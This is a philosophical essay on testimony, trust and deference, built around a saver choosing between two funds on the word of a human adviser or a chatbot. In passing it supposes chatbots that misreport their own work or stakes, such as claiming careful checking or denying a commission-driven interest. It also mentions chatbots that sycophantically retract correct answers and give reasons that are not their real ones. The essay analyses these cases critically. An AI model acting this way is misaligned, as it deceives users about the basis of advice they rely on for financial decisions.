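A chatbot that congratulates two savers on two different funds misleads them only if each takes its answer as an honest assessment. People routinely take one another's answers that way, usually without asking for evidence, and the second argument for the objection is that they are mostly right to. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, and their examples nearly always involve human speakers. The example here is therefore a human adviser who tells a saver which fund to buy, as confidently as the chatbot and with the same remark about what other savers do. This leaves aside whether a chatbot can give its word.

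### Good reasons without the evidence

Nobody could check more than a small part of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own unchecked beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but not all. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 book on testimony, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), gives more basic examples, such as the circulation of the blood, which most people have never examined, and the birth of a baby, which many have never seen.

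Suppose a doctor has read the trials of a drug and her patient hasn't. Hardwig says the patient has good reason to believe that the doctor has good reason to believe that the drug works. The patient knows about her training and perhaps her record, but Hardwig denies that these facts about the doctor are evidence about the drug. One reason is that the case for the drug is no stronger after the patient learns that his doctor has read the trials. Another is that when a chain of people believe something on one another's word, the whole chain is worthless unless somebody at the end of it has examined the evidence.

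In Hardwig's view, the patient is still rational, and he would be less rational if he insisted on working everything out for himself, because his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig cites a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig's view is awkward for the bypassing test. If he is right, a doctor who says only "take this, it works" has offered her patient no evidence to weigh. If every influence had to be either rational persuasion or bypassing, her plain answer would count as bypassing. A defender can reply that a doctor's word is itself evidence, which the patient weighs by judging the doctor. Hardwig knows this reply and thinks the dispute depends on what "evidence" means. But the reply helps the test only if judging the speaker counts as weighing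 reasons, and philosophers disagree about how much a listener has to judge the speaker.

### Whether a listener needs grounds for trust

Reductionists hold that trusting a speaker is reasonable only if the listener has ordinary grounds for it, from perception, memory and past experience. The view goes back to David Hume. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common than reasoning from what others report, and that people could not live without it. Hume held that this reasoning rests on experience, since we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right, much as seeing does. A listener may believe what she hears unless she has a defeater, a reason that removes her justification for trusting the source.

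Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid supported the second view by pointing to children. If trust came from experience, he said, it would be weakest in small children, who have the least experience, yet theirs is the strongest. Later experiments complicate this a little by showing that children's trust is selective very early, even if they don't reason their way to it. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer to believe a kind speaker over a nasty one, although they don't understand until about four that a known liar's statement is false.

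According to *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a Metanexus review of his book, Coady argues that a public language is possible only if testimony is reliable. Roughly, nobody could learn the word "dog" from people who used it at random.

Tyler Burge's acceptance principle, from 1993, is the best-known modern version of anti-reductionism. Under this principle, a person is entitled to accept something that is intelligible and that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. He also compares testimony with memory. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, someone working through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier steps available, but memory adds nothing to their justification. Burge thinks understanding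 a speaker can preserve a claim in the same way. The weak point in Burge's argument is that lying is often rational, so a rational source is not enough to make a message likely to be true.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, is the most developed attack on a general right to trust. She reconstructs the argument for that right as follows:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A listener generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
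3. So listeners must have a right to trust speakers without confirming it.

Fricker accepts the first claim and denies the second. She agrees that nobody could justify testimony as a whole from scratch, since each of us learned to speak and think by simply believing adults. But a listener only has to judge whether this speaker is right about this matter, and can use everything she already knows to do so. Someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be relied on about what she had for breakfast, and someone careful may be unreliable about a quarrel in her own family. In reply to Coady's argument from language, Fricker says that universal lying would destroy a language, but that a language can survive a great deal of lying, with no limit on how often any one person lies.

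Fricker holds that a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if she is sincere and competent on the subject. The listener may assume sincerity by default, provided he stays alert for signs of insincerity. He may also assume competence by default on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own name, their job, or what is on the table in front of them. On other subjects, he needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances before judging her competent.

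A listener is alert as long as they would notice signs of untrustworthiness and respond to them, which Fricker says usually happens unconsciously. "Well, she seemed perfectly normal" can be an adequate defence of a belief, even if the listener can't say what gave them that impression. So even the stricter view in this debate doesn't require the conscious deliberation that one reading of the bypassing test does.

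### The saver and a human adviser

Under Burge's principle, the saver may believe the adviser straight away, since she understood him and knows of no reason to doubt what he said. Fricker would let her believe by default that he has worked at the firm for nine years, but not that one fund is better than the other. People are often wrong about funds, so she would first need to know something about his competence, and a qualification or a good record might be enough. Fricker adds that it is reasonable to check more when more is at stake, which matters if the saver is investing most of her pension.

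Suppose this adviser has the qualification but earns a commission and would have recommended the same fund regardless of its quality. If nothing in his manner or surroundings reveals this, the saver seems justified on either view, because both set conditions mainly for the listener and she has met them.

Jennifer Lackey has argued since 2006 that both sides leave out half of the exchange. Against a general right to trust, she describes a man who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary written in English, and who believes its first sentence. He has no reason to distrust it, but he also has no idea whether these aliens record facts in such books or make things up. In another of her cases, a man has excellent reasons to trust a friend, who sends him to somebody she considers an authority on birds. The supposed authority is usually wrong about birds. Lackey says that however good the man's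 reasons are, he doesn't gain knowledge from the supposed authority, even on the one occasion when she happens to be right. So what the speaker says has to be reliable, and the listener needs some positive reason for trust and no defeater.

Lackey's view explains what is missing in the commission case, where the saver did nothing wrong but the adviser's word was still no guide to the fund. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that views combining the two camps still have the problems they were meant to solve. Small children, for instance, have few positive reasons for trusting anyone, yet learn a great deal from what adults tell them. That problem matters less for adults choosing investments.

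### Whether listeners can spot a liar

Fricker's defence of monitoring depends on the claim that few people are expert deceivers, so a liar's manner very often gives him away. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

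An honest manner can therefore be treated like any other cue. It accompanied 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, a ratio of about 1.15. This is much closer to the ratio for the ruined citations in the earlier example than to the ratio for the honest citations.

The experiments typically use as many lies as truths, whereas everyday talk is presumably more honest. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that a listener judges them by manner at the rates Bond and DePaulo found:

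| Listener | Truths believed | Lies believed | Right about | Share of believed statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everyone | 900 | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Judges by manner | 549 | 53 | 596 | 91% |

The suspicious listener avoids believing 47 lies but rejects 351 truths. Real listeners would probably become less suspicious where lies are rare, but they would then believe almost everyone. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine how the usual even split of truths and lies affects the results.

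One reason for the poor scores is that liars show few signs of lying. Levine (2018) reports that people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervously. But of 158 behaviours that researchers have examined, most had no link with lying, and the rest had mostly weak ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) suggests that people fail more because there are few good signs than because they rely on the wrong ones. A deceiver can therefore benefit from seeming credible. In a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't.

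*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) concludes that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. Michaelian accepts Fricker's argument that listeners need grounds for trust but denies that monitoring supplies them, which would leave people with much less knowledge from testimony than they suppose. He softens this conclusion because people outside laboratories usually discover lies later, from documents, other people or a confession.

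Those other ways suggest how to repair Fricker's view. The judges in the experiments could watch a stranger but couldn't ask who was paying him. The saver can ask her adviser who pays him, and if he says "nobody but you", she may be able to check that with his firm or a regulator. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against trusting one's sense of a person's manner, but hardly any evidence against finding out about his circumstances.

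### Why most speakers are honest

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms for screening what others tell them. Their argument is evolutionary. Speakers and listeners share some interests but rarely all of them, so speakers often benefit from misleading listeners. If listeners had no defence, believing others would have harmed them more than it helped, and they would have stopped listening.

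People are poor at detecting lies, which seems to refute the theory that listeners are vigilant against deception, and Michaelian questioned the theory in a later paper. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. Ticket inspectors illustrate how this could work. They check few passengers, but most people buy tickets because the inspectors exist. Similarly, a listener who rarely notices a lie when she hears it can still make lying risky if she finds out later and tells her friends. Critics can answer that social norms would keep most people honest without vigilance, but the two explanations are hard to separate, since people who enforce a norm against lying are being vigilant.

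Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, defended the theory in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are harder to fool than psychologists assume, and that most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. He also argues that listeners do better to consider what the speaker wants and whether he will have to answer for what he says than to read his face. On that account, vigilance is weakest where the listener can't see the speaker's interests and will never deal with him again. The saver is in that position if the adviser hides his commission and the fund's poor results take twenty years to show.

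### Deferring to cues as a response to evidence

In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy (2022) uses the social character of knowledge to explain why many people reject climate science or vaccines. He thinks they form these beliefs much as everyone else forms true ones, by deferring to people who seem trustworthy, whereas the usual explanation is that they reason badly. He distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, from higher-order evidence, which includes evidence about who can be trusted. For the saver, a table of charges is first-order evidence and the adviser's qualification is higher-order evidence. Levy thinks people who go by confidence or popularity are responding to higher-order evidence, though psychologists often describe them as ignoring the evidence.

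If he is right, the second step of the objection is secure, and so is much of the third, because following such cues would be an exercise of reason even when it happens automatically. An earlier paper, *Due deference to denialism* (Levy 2019), shows how the process can go wrong without anyone becoming less rational. People decide whom to trust by looking for evidence of goodwill and competence. Once the answer to a question becomes a sign of political allegiance, merely asserting the scientific answer can make a speaker look like an opponent, and so seem untrustworthy.

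Levy therefore blames most bad beliefs on the environment, which others have polluted with fake expertise and misleading signs of authority. Cleaning up that environment would help more than teaching people to think harder.

Simpson and Handfield (2025) call themselves friends of this approach to policy but reject the claim about rationality that Levy bases it on. They take him to hold that people may defer without question to putative authorities because of their status as experts. But a putative authority may be a fraud, and if status is enough, the saver is as rational when she defers to a fraud with a framed certificate as when she defers to a real adviser. Levy can accept that and blame the fraud, but then "rational" no longer distinguishes a saver who would stop deferring if she heard about the commission from one who would carry on regardless. Only the first seems to be responding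 to evidence about whom to trust. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023) similarly argue in *What is left of irrationality?* that people defer actively, and can do so well or badly. In his reply to a symposium on the book, Levy still defends the view that bad beliefs are in an important way rational, but admits gaps in the account.

### When trust is reasonable and when a speaker abuses it

A listener can reasonably go by the practice the speaker belongs to, meaning what people in that role normally do and what keeps them doing it. Strangers who give directions generally know the area and gain nothing by lying. Qualified advisers have passed examinations and, where regulators do their job, can lose their licence. Trust in someone's word is reasonable when such a practice makes it a good sign of the truth and the listener has no particular reason to doubt it. A speaker abuses that trust when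 he relies on the practice to be believed but is not bound by it himself.

Fricker distinguishes two strengths of defeater. Some facts, such as a conviction for fraud, are strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy. Others, usually including a commission, only give reason to doubt the speaker. The commission doesn't show that the fund is bad, but the saver should no longer take the adviser's word without looking further. Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer include a personal stake, bad faith and covering for colleagues. He adds that these matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument itself.

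Being bound by a practice has to mean more than being subject to its rules, since a swindler is subject to the law. It means that the rules actually govern what the speaker says, so that he would have said something else if the evidence available to him had been different. This is the question already asked about single cues, now applied to a person's word. Considering the practice adds what the listener was entitled to expect:

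| Case | Is it reasonable to take the speaker's word? | Does the speaker abuse the trust? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives directions to the station | Yes | No |
| A qualified adviser compares the funds carefully and turns out to be wrong | Yes | No |
| An equally qualified adviser recommends whatever pays him, and nothing gives him away | Yes, if most such advisers are honest | Yes |
| The same adviser, after a friend has mentioned the commission | Not without checking | He still tries to |
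| A salesman at a stand marked "Our funds" praises one of them | Not as impartial advice | No |
| A sincere amateur explains his theory of the markets | No | No |

In the third case, Lackey would deny that the saver gained knowledge, because the adviser's own statements are unreliable. But that judgment is about the saver's belief, and the saver still acted sensibly.

Some speakers are bound by only part of the practice that leads people to trust them. Suppose an adviser may recommend funds from only five companies. He compares their funds honestly and tells a saver that one is "the best you can get", knowing she assumes he has looked at the whole market. His advice does depend on the facts, since he would have named a different fund if the evidence about the five had been different. But he is still using the trust she gives him because she thinks his search was wider than it was. He could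 have said "the best of the five I can offer" and lost only some of his authority.

An honest adviser can also be misled. If fund companies publish only the studies that favor their products, an adviser who reads them carefully will pass on their conclusions in good faith. His word is then unreliable, though the saver has no way of knowing it. He hasn't abused her trust, but the companies have abused both his and hers.

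## Deciding whether an AI can give testimony

A saver who learns that her adviser earned a commission on a fund can complain that he told her it was the best one. It is less clear that she could complain this way about a chatbot. If it answers "the first fund is better", it may have told her so, or she may only have read the output of an instrument, as she would read 39 degrees off a thermometer. The difference affects the bypassing test, because an instrument can be wrong but cannot abuse her trust as a speaker can.

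### What a speaker has to do

Philosophers usually expect someone who gives testimony to believe what she says, intend to communicate it, and take responsibility for its truth.

Belief is the easiest of these to do without. Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately, so her pupils learn something from her that she doesn't believe. Philosophers also dispute whether testimony requires intention. Freiman (2024) explains in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey counts something as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or if the audience reasonably takes it that way. This includes a private diary published after the writer's death. It seems to include what chatbots say too, but Lackey reserves testimony for persons.

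The assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defended separately in 2005, centers on the speaker's responsibility for what they say. Suppose a detective finds a gardener's muddy footprints in a kitchen. She can infer that he was there whether or not he meant to leave them. If he tells her that he was there, he gives her a different kind of reason, because he vouches for the claim and she can hold him to it. Moran thinks speakers make their words a reason for belief by taking on this responsibility, and Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. The view explains why people feel slighted when a friend doesn't believe them, and why rechecking a thermometer slights no one.

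Lackey objects that a speaker gives an assurance only to the person being addressed. If the saver's neighbour overhears the adviser, the adviser has assured the neighbour of nothing, yet the neighbour has as good a reason as the saver to think that the fund is better. So the assurance may explain why the saver has a complaint against the adviser, but not why she was right to believe him. If so, an AI could be an excellent source of information even though she would have nobody to complain to.

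### Reading an instrument

The simplest answer is that a chatbot is an instrument. Freiman connects this answer with Steven Shapin's history of seventeenth-century English science, in which people trusted the word of gentlemen because gentlemen seemed free of the economic pressure that might tempt a merchant to lie. An instrument has no character to trust in this way. Sanford Goldberg adds that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. Fricker calls automatic train announcements "fake testimony". She also thinks a passenger who learns that the voice is automatic keeps her grounds for believing it, presumably because they always rested on the railway's competence at running its announcements.

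A chatbot is only partly like a thermometer. A thermometer gives a reading that somebody has to interpret, while a chatbot gives finished sentences, including reasons. People also know why a thermometer works. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes scientists' current AI systems as measuring instruments that learn how to turn data into a result, whereas older instruments relied on a fixed function with a physical basis. Users who lack a theory of why an instrument works depend more on its record. A thermometer measures one thing, but a chatbot answers questions about pensions, boilers and medieval taxes, so a good record on boilers is little evidence that it is reliable on pensions.

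### Widening the definition

Freiman thinks that neither "instrument" nor "testimony" fits, and proposes a new concept, "AI-testimony". Someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the following hold:

1. The system's output states a claim, or she can infer one from it.
2. An AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
3. She experiences it much as she would experience testimony from a person.
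4. The claim is true.

The second condition excludes a recorded train announcement and a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother, since the message is the brother's own testimony. Freiman accepts that AI systems have no intentions and that nobody can properly trust or blame them. He assigns those questions to the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them.

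Bell's master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), offers a counterexample to the definition. A student has several chatbots write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one version and hands it in. Her professor sees that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. This looks like a good case of AI-testimony, but the definition may exclude it because a human chose the text.

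The third condition is also weak because designers control it. Freiman mentions chatbots that display their answers slowly, as if somebody were typing. If a company removed this effect, its answers would resemble human testimony less but be just as accurate. So the definition picks out a phenomenon worth studying, but it doesn't help the saver decide what to believe.

Other philosophers change the existing concepts. An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source much better placed than oneself to reach the truth. Bell discusses Rico Hauswald, who redefines it as anything that gives strong enough indications of the truth that a person should adopt the belief they suggest. On this definition, AI systems can be authorities without having beliefs. Bell objects that a tree would then be one too, because its rings reliably indicate its age.

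Billy Wheeler argued in 2020 that some robots can testify. He distinguishes testifiers from instruments by their ability to deceive, and engineers can design robots that deceive. His account fits the saver's situation better than Hauswald's definition because it explains why she has to consider honesty as well as accuracy. But a butcher can rig his scales to read heavy, and nobody thinks the scales are lying. Wheeler could reply that the butcher uses the scales to deceive his customers, but then one can also say that the fund company uses the chatbot to deceive the saver.

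### Borrowing someone else's word

Perhaps, then, the chatbot passes on someone else's testimony. In 2013 Philip Nickel proposed treating machine speech as "proxy speech", for which law or convention makes another person or organisation responsible. Courts can apply this idea. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

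Legal responsibility differs from testimony, however. Nobody at the company that makes a general-purpose chatbot has considered whether the saver's first fund is better than her second, so nobody there has a view to pass on. At most, the company can vouch for its process, as a laboratory vouches for its blood tests without having an opinion about each patient.

The people who wrote the texts that the model learned from did have opinions, and some of them wrote about funds. But an answer that blends thousands of documents may contain a claim that none of those people made. Borrowed testimony works best when the chatbot reports one source that the saver could find. The chatbot is then like the phone reading out the brother's message, whereas a chatbot that invents a citation is like a phone reading out a message that no one sent.

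Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn ask the narrower question of whether AI systems can make assertions. They think an entity has to meet two requirements to do so: its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Training for correctness may give a model's outputs the right function, but they think such a model still cannot face sanctions. They allow that a person can use an AI to make assertions on their own behalf.

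Training on human ratings is arguably a kind of sanction, because it makes low-rated answers less likely. But raters penalise only what looks wrong to them in a few minutes. A saver who learns after ten years that a model recommended a poor fund cannot penalise that model in a comparable way, because the company will have replaced it long before.

### Something between an instrument and an expert

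Some philosophers reject the choice between treating chatbots as instruments and treating them as speakers. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems both with classing beliefs from chatbots as instrument-based and with relying only on the category of testimony. It proposes a classification that doesn't depend on the chatbot's properties.

The same debate has taken place over expertise. People often argue that a patient who trusts a doctor without following her reasoning may trust an AI in the same way, since both are "black boxes" to him. Boisseau (2026), as summarised on PhilPeople, disputes the analogy and denies that shared opacity entitles AI systems to the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert.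 They suggest that AI may be a new case, in which a scientific instrument can also be an expert.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue instead that AI systems lack abilities that expertise requires. They hold that a person who has successfully made an AI system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid, rather than the AI system, can be an expert and a proper object of trust. This account suits a radiologist who uses an AI every day and knows when to overrule it, but not the saver, who has no expertise to contribute.

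### Keeping the concept and using it as a model

Bell calls projects like Freiman's and Hauswald's "revisionary" and thinks they put the effort in the wrong place. Even a perfect definition of AI-testimony would not help someone choose between two chatbots that recommend different funds. Bell would leave the definition of testimony alone and treat the chatbot as if it were a human speaker for the purpose of answering a particular question, much as a scientist reasons about a model. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher Mary Hesse:

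1. The human speaker and the AI resemble each other in some observable ways.
2. In the human case, those features explain the thing one wants to know about, such as whether the speaker deserves reliance.
3. No known difference between the two breaks that connection.

A layperson choosing between human experts can ask whether other experts agree, how often each has been right, and who has an interest in the answer. These questions help because they bear on how likely each expert is to be correct, and they help in choosing between the two chatbots for the same reason. Sincerity, however, doesn't carry over to chatbots. Bell lists it, along with intentions, among the human characteristics with no AI counterpart, and lists training on human feedback among the AI characteristics with no human counterpart.

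For the bypassing test, the method can therefore help decide whether the saver's reliance was reasonable, but not whether the chatbot abused her trust, if abuse requires an insincere speaker. Bell also treats improper exclusions from the training data as the counterpart of an expert's outside interests. This fits the saver's case badly, because the interest behind the commission chatbot comes from a contract between its company and the fund.

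Bell allows for adjusting the model, though. His example is a medical chatbot with a flat manner, for which one might imagine a nurse who shows no emotion. For the saver, one could imagine an adviser who reads from a script, has no idea that his employer earns a commission, and forgets every client overnight. His employer is manipulating her through him, but he isn't lying to her, and he has no useful answer if she asks who is paying. One can still ask whether the answer would have changed if the evidence had been different, since that doesn't depend on anybody's sincerity.

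### What a chatbot's statements about itself are worth

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people already treat chatbots as speakers. They challenge a chatbot's answers, accept corrections, expect consistency and get annoyed by evasion, whereas they check a thermometer only for accuracy, not honesty. Petruzella uses Miranda Fricker's distinction between an "informant", whom one engages with as a speaker, and a "mere source", from which one gathers data. He objects that people treat a chatbot as an informant about history or law but as a mere source when it describes its own inner states. Without claiming that anyone should believe those descriptions, he asks for the same procedure in both cases, since refusing to consider a whole class of statements looks like prejudice.

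Petruzella concedes that people take some self-descriptions seriously, such as statements of uncertainty, but finds it suspiciously convenient that they don't do the same for claims about experience, which might create moral obligations if taken seriously.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives a principled reason for a boundary. A machine's statement is evidence about its own inner state only if the statement is about that machine and depends on the state it reports. Šekrst traced the origin of such statements in two families of small models whose developers have published their training stages, using forty test items and about 90,000 generated continuations. Stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text used at the start of training, but common in the small set of example dialogues that people selected for later stages. When Šekrst removed the formatting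 that marks each speaker's turn, the trained models largely returned to their earlier behaviour. A trained denial is therefore no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The largest of these models had 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst says that no conclusion about much larger systems can be drawn from the data.

By the same standard, a chatbot's statement that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 can be good evidence. Historians got the date from records, and the people who wrote the training texts got it from historians, so the statement depends indirectly on the fact. Treating the two kinds of statement differently can therefore be consistent.

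But the saver also relies on a chatbot's statements about itself, such as "I'm confident", "I compared the charges" and "I have no stake in which fund you choose". The saver needs some reason to think each one is accurate. Researchers can test whether the chatbot is right more often when it says it is confident, and a log can show whether it looked up the charges. The statement about having no stake is the least useful. An adviser who falsely denies taking a commission risks his job, but a chatbot may deny having a stake because assistants in its training dialogues did, whatever its maker has agreed with the fund. The saver should ask the company or a regulator instead.

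### What each answer does to the bypassing test

If the chatbot is an instrument, only its track record can justify relying on it. Suppose it writes "I've looked into this carefully for you" as often with its bad recommendations as with its good ones. The phrase then gives the saver no more information about the quality of the advice than a citation attached to every answer would, and a company that adds it to make answers more persuasive is exploiting her habit of trusting people who take care. If the phrase came much more often with the good recommendations, it would be a useful reading even though nobody had taken any care. So on this view, signs of sincerity are worthless until somebody shows that they vary with the quality of the advice. The answer "buy the first fund" doesn't bypass her reason just because it comes without an argument, any more than a thermometer's reading does.

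If the chatbot is a speaker, the saver may be entitled to take its word on some subjects without a track record, as she would a stranger's. But a speaker who earns that kind of trust must be answerable, which means giving reasons when challenged, withdrawing mistakes and facing some consequences for them. Chatbots readily offer reasons and withdrawals, but the withdrawals are hard to interpret because a sycophantic chatbot will also apologise when it was right and the user was wrong. The consequences have to fall on a company or a person. A company that designs a warm, first-person adviser invites trust, and if it then disclaims all responsibility in small print, nobody is answerable for the advice. On the assurance view, that is wrong in itself, even if the advice is usually good.

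| What the chatbot is | What the saver can go on | Who wrongs her in the commission case |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument | Its record on questions like hers | The company, which rigged the instrument |
| A proxy for the company | The company's competence, honesty and liability | The company, which abused her trust |
| A speaker in its own right | Its word, if she has no reason to doubt it and something holds it to account | The chatbot, and probably the company too |
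| A new kind of source | Its record, and the people who test and oversee it | Whoever had the responsibility, which still has to be worked out |

The positions have much the same practical implications. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set aside whether AI systems really have beliefs and base trust on demonstrable competence, on whether others can show the system to be wrong, and on good habits of inquiry. Whichever row of the table she accepted, a cautious saver would look for the chatbot's results on similar questions, find out from another source who profits from the advice, and ignore the chatbot's warmth.

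When a model has no record, the two positions differ mainly over easy matters. If nobody has tested a newly released model on funds, the instrument view implies that she should wait for the tests or do without the advice. On the speaker view she might start from trust, but not about funds, where she would want some sign of competence even from a human adviser. On an easier matter, such as whether a shop opens on Sundays, a defender of the speaker view can accept the new model's word at once, while a defender of the instrument view needs at least the record of similar models.

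## Judging when deference to an AI is warranted

Suppose the saver does have a record to go by. Independent testers have put thousands of questions about savings to a chatbot, and it was right far more often than people like her are. She has read a little about the two funds and leans towards the second, but the chatbot recommends the first. If she defers, she accepts the recommendation because the chatbot made it, without judging the reasons for it herself. Philosophers disagree about how much weight, if any, she should then give to the reasons she already had.

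### Letting a verdict replace one's own reasons

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. Under this definition, the source must be in a much better position than the person to reach the truth and must be able and prepared to help the person reach it, and the person must correctly believe this. Authority is relative, so a pharmacist can be an authority on painkillers for most of her customers but not for a pharmacologist.

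Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* for preemption, the view that an authority's verdict on a question should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them. Her main argument concerns track records. If a source is right more often than you are, you do best by adopting its answers, and balancing them against your own reasons will make you right less often.

Suppose a user who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time answer 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 380 questions. The AI is right on 315 of these and the user on 65. If she overrules the AI without being able to tell which 65 she got right, she loses nearly five right answers for each one she gains.

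Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a more careful version by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, which deals with degrees of confidence. If a layperson knows that an expert is 90% sure of something, and her own reading moves her to 88%, she has reason to think her figure is less accurate than the expert's. But she has to set aside only evidence within the expert's subject, and only while she has no reason to believe the expert ignored it. Jennifer Lackey objected that a layperson could do better by following the expert except when she is sure the expert is wrong. Grundmann replied that laypeople are often sure of things that are false.

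Preemption poses the same problem for the bypassing test as Hardwig's view of testimony does. A defender can again reply that a person used her reason when she judged the source, but that reply depends on how well she judged it.

### Keeping one's own reasons in play

On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is a weighty reason that one should consider together with one's own reasons. Lange adopts a version of this view for AI because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

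The first objection is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. Authorities overlook things, and a layperson sometimes knows a fact that the authority doesn't. An AI's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons, so the saver may never mention that she will need her money in two years.

The second objection, about entrenchment, is that someone who has grown up trusting a corrupt authority will find it hard to reconsider if she has to set aside her own reasons whenever that authority speaks. Lange adds that an AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn her, and that it may influence what else she reads. He overstates the difference between AI and human authorities, at least for chatbots. A user can ask a chatbot the same question in ten separate conversations and see whether the answers agree, a test few human gurus would allow.

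The third objection is that people who defer to an AI lose their own reasons for a belief and get none in return. A doctor who gives up her own reading of a scan for an AI's unexplained verdict has a diagnosis but no reasons for it. Chatbots do give reasons, but Mirsky and colleagues warned that these are not always the real ones.

Lange's user withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

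1. The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers and buys the same fund as Constantin and Grundmann's user. This brings Lange close to his opponents, who also make an exception for evidence that the expert ignored.

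The views still differ over how sure the saver should be. In the example with 1,000 questions, the AI is right on 83% of the questions where it and the person disagree and 94% of those where they agree. A total evidence theorist would therefore have the saver follow the chatbot in both cases, but with less confidence when she had leaned the other way. A preemptionist would have her 90% sure in both, and can say that the chatbot has probably taken account of everything she read, so her leaning is hardly separate evidence. The difference matters if she can also wait or spend an evening checking, because on the total evidence view a disagreement is a reason to do so.

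### Telling which questions the AI is good at

The first of Lange's conditions assumes that the user can recognise the limits of the AI's domain. Suppose 80% of her questions fall inside it, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and the AI is right only half the time on the other 20%. She is right 65% of the time on both kinds. She would be right 82% of the time if she always deferred (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), 65% if she never deferred, and 85% if she deferred only inside the domain (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.65).

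So selective deference is best if she can tell the two kinds of question apart. Usually she will make mistakes. Let h be the share of outside questions on which she rightly goes her own way, and m the share of inside questions on which she wrongly does so. Then

share right = 0.82 + 0.03h − 0.20m

The 0.03 comes from a gain of 15 points on a fifth of the questions, and the 0.20 comes from a loss of 25 points on the other four fifths.

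| How she uses the AI | Goes her own way outside its domain (h) | Goes her own way inside it (m) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers only inside the domain, and never mistakes it | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Judges the domain well | 80% | 10% | 82.4% |
| Always defers | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Judges the domain moderately well | 60% | 20% | 79.8% |
| Overrules the AI at random, one time in five | 20% | 20% | 78.6% |
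| Never defers | 100% | 100% | 65% |

To get more answers right than someone who always defers, a user has to be more than 6.7 times as likely to rely on her own judgment outside the AI's domain as inside it. A user who is only three times as likely to do so has some insight into the AI's limits, but she would get more answers right by always deferring.

How well always deferring works depends on the mix of questions, though. If fewer than 37.5% of her questions fell inside the domain, always deferring would be worse than never deferring. Somebody who asks a general chatbot about recipes, rashes and inheritance tax may have no idea what her mix is. The averages also count every mistake equally, but mistakes on questions outside the domain may do the most harm.

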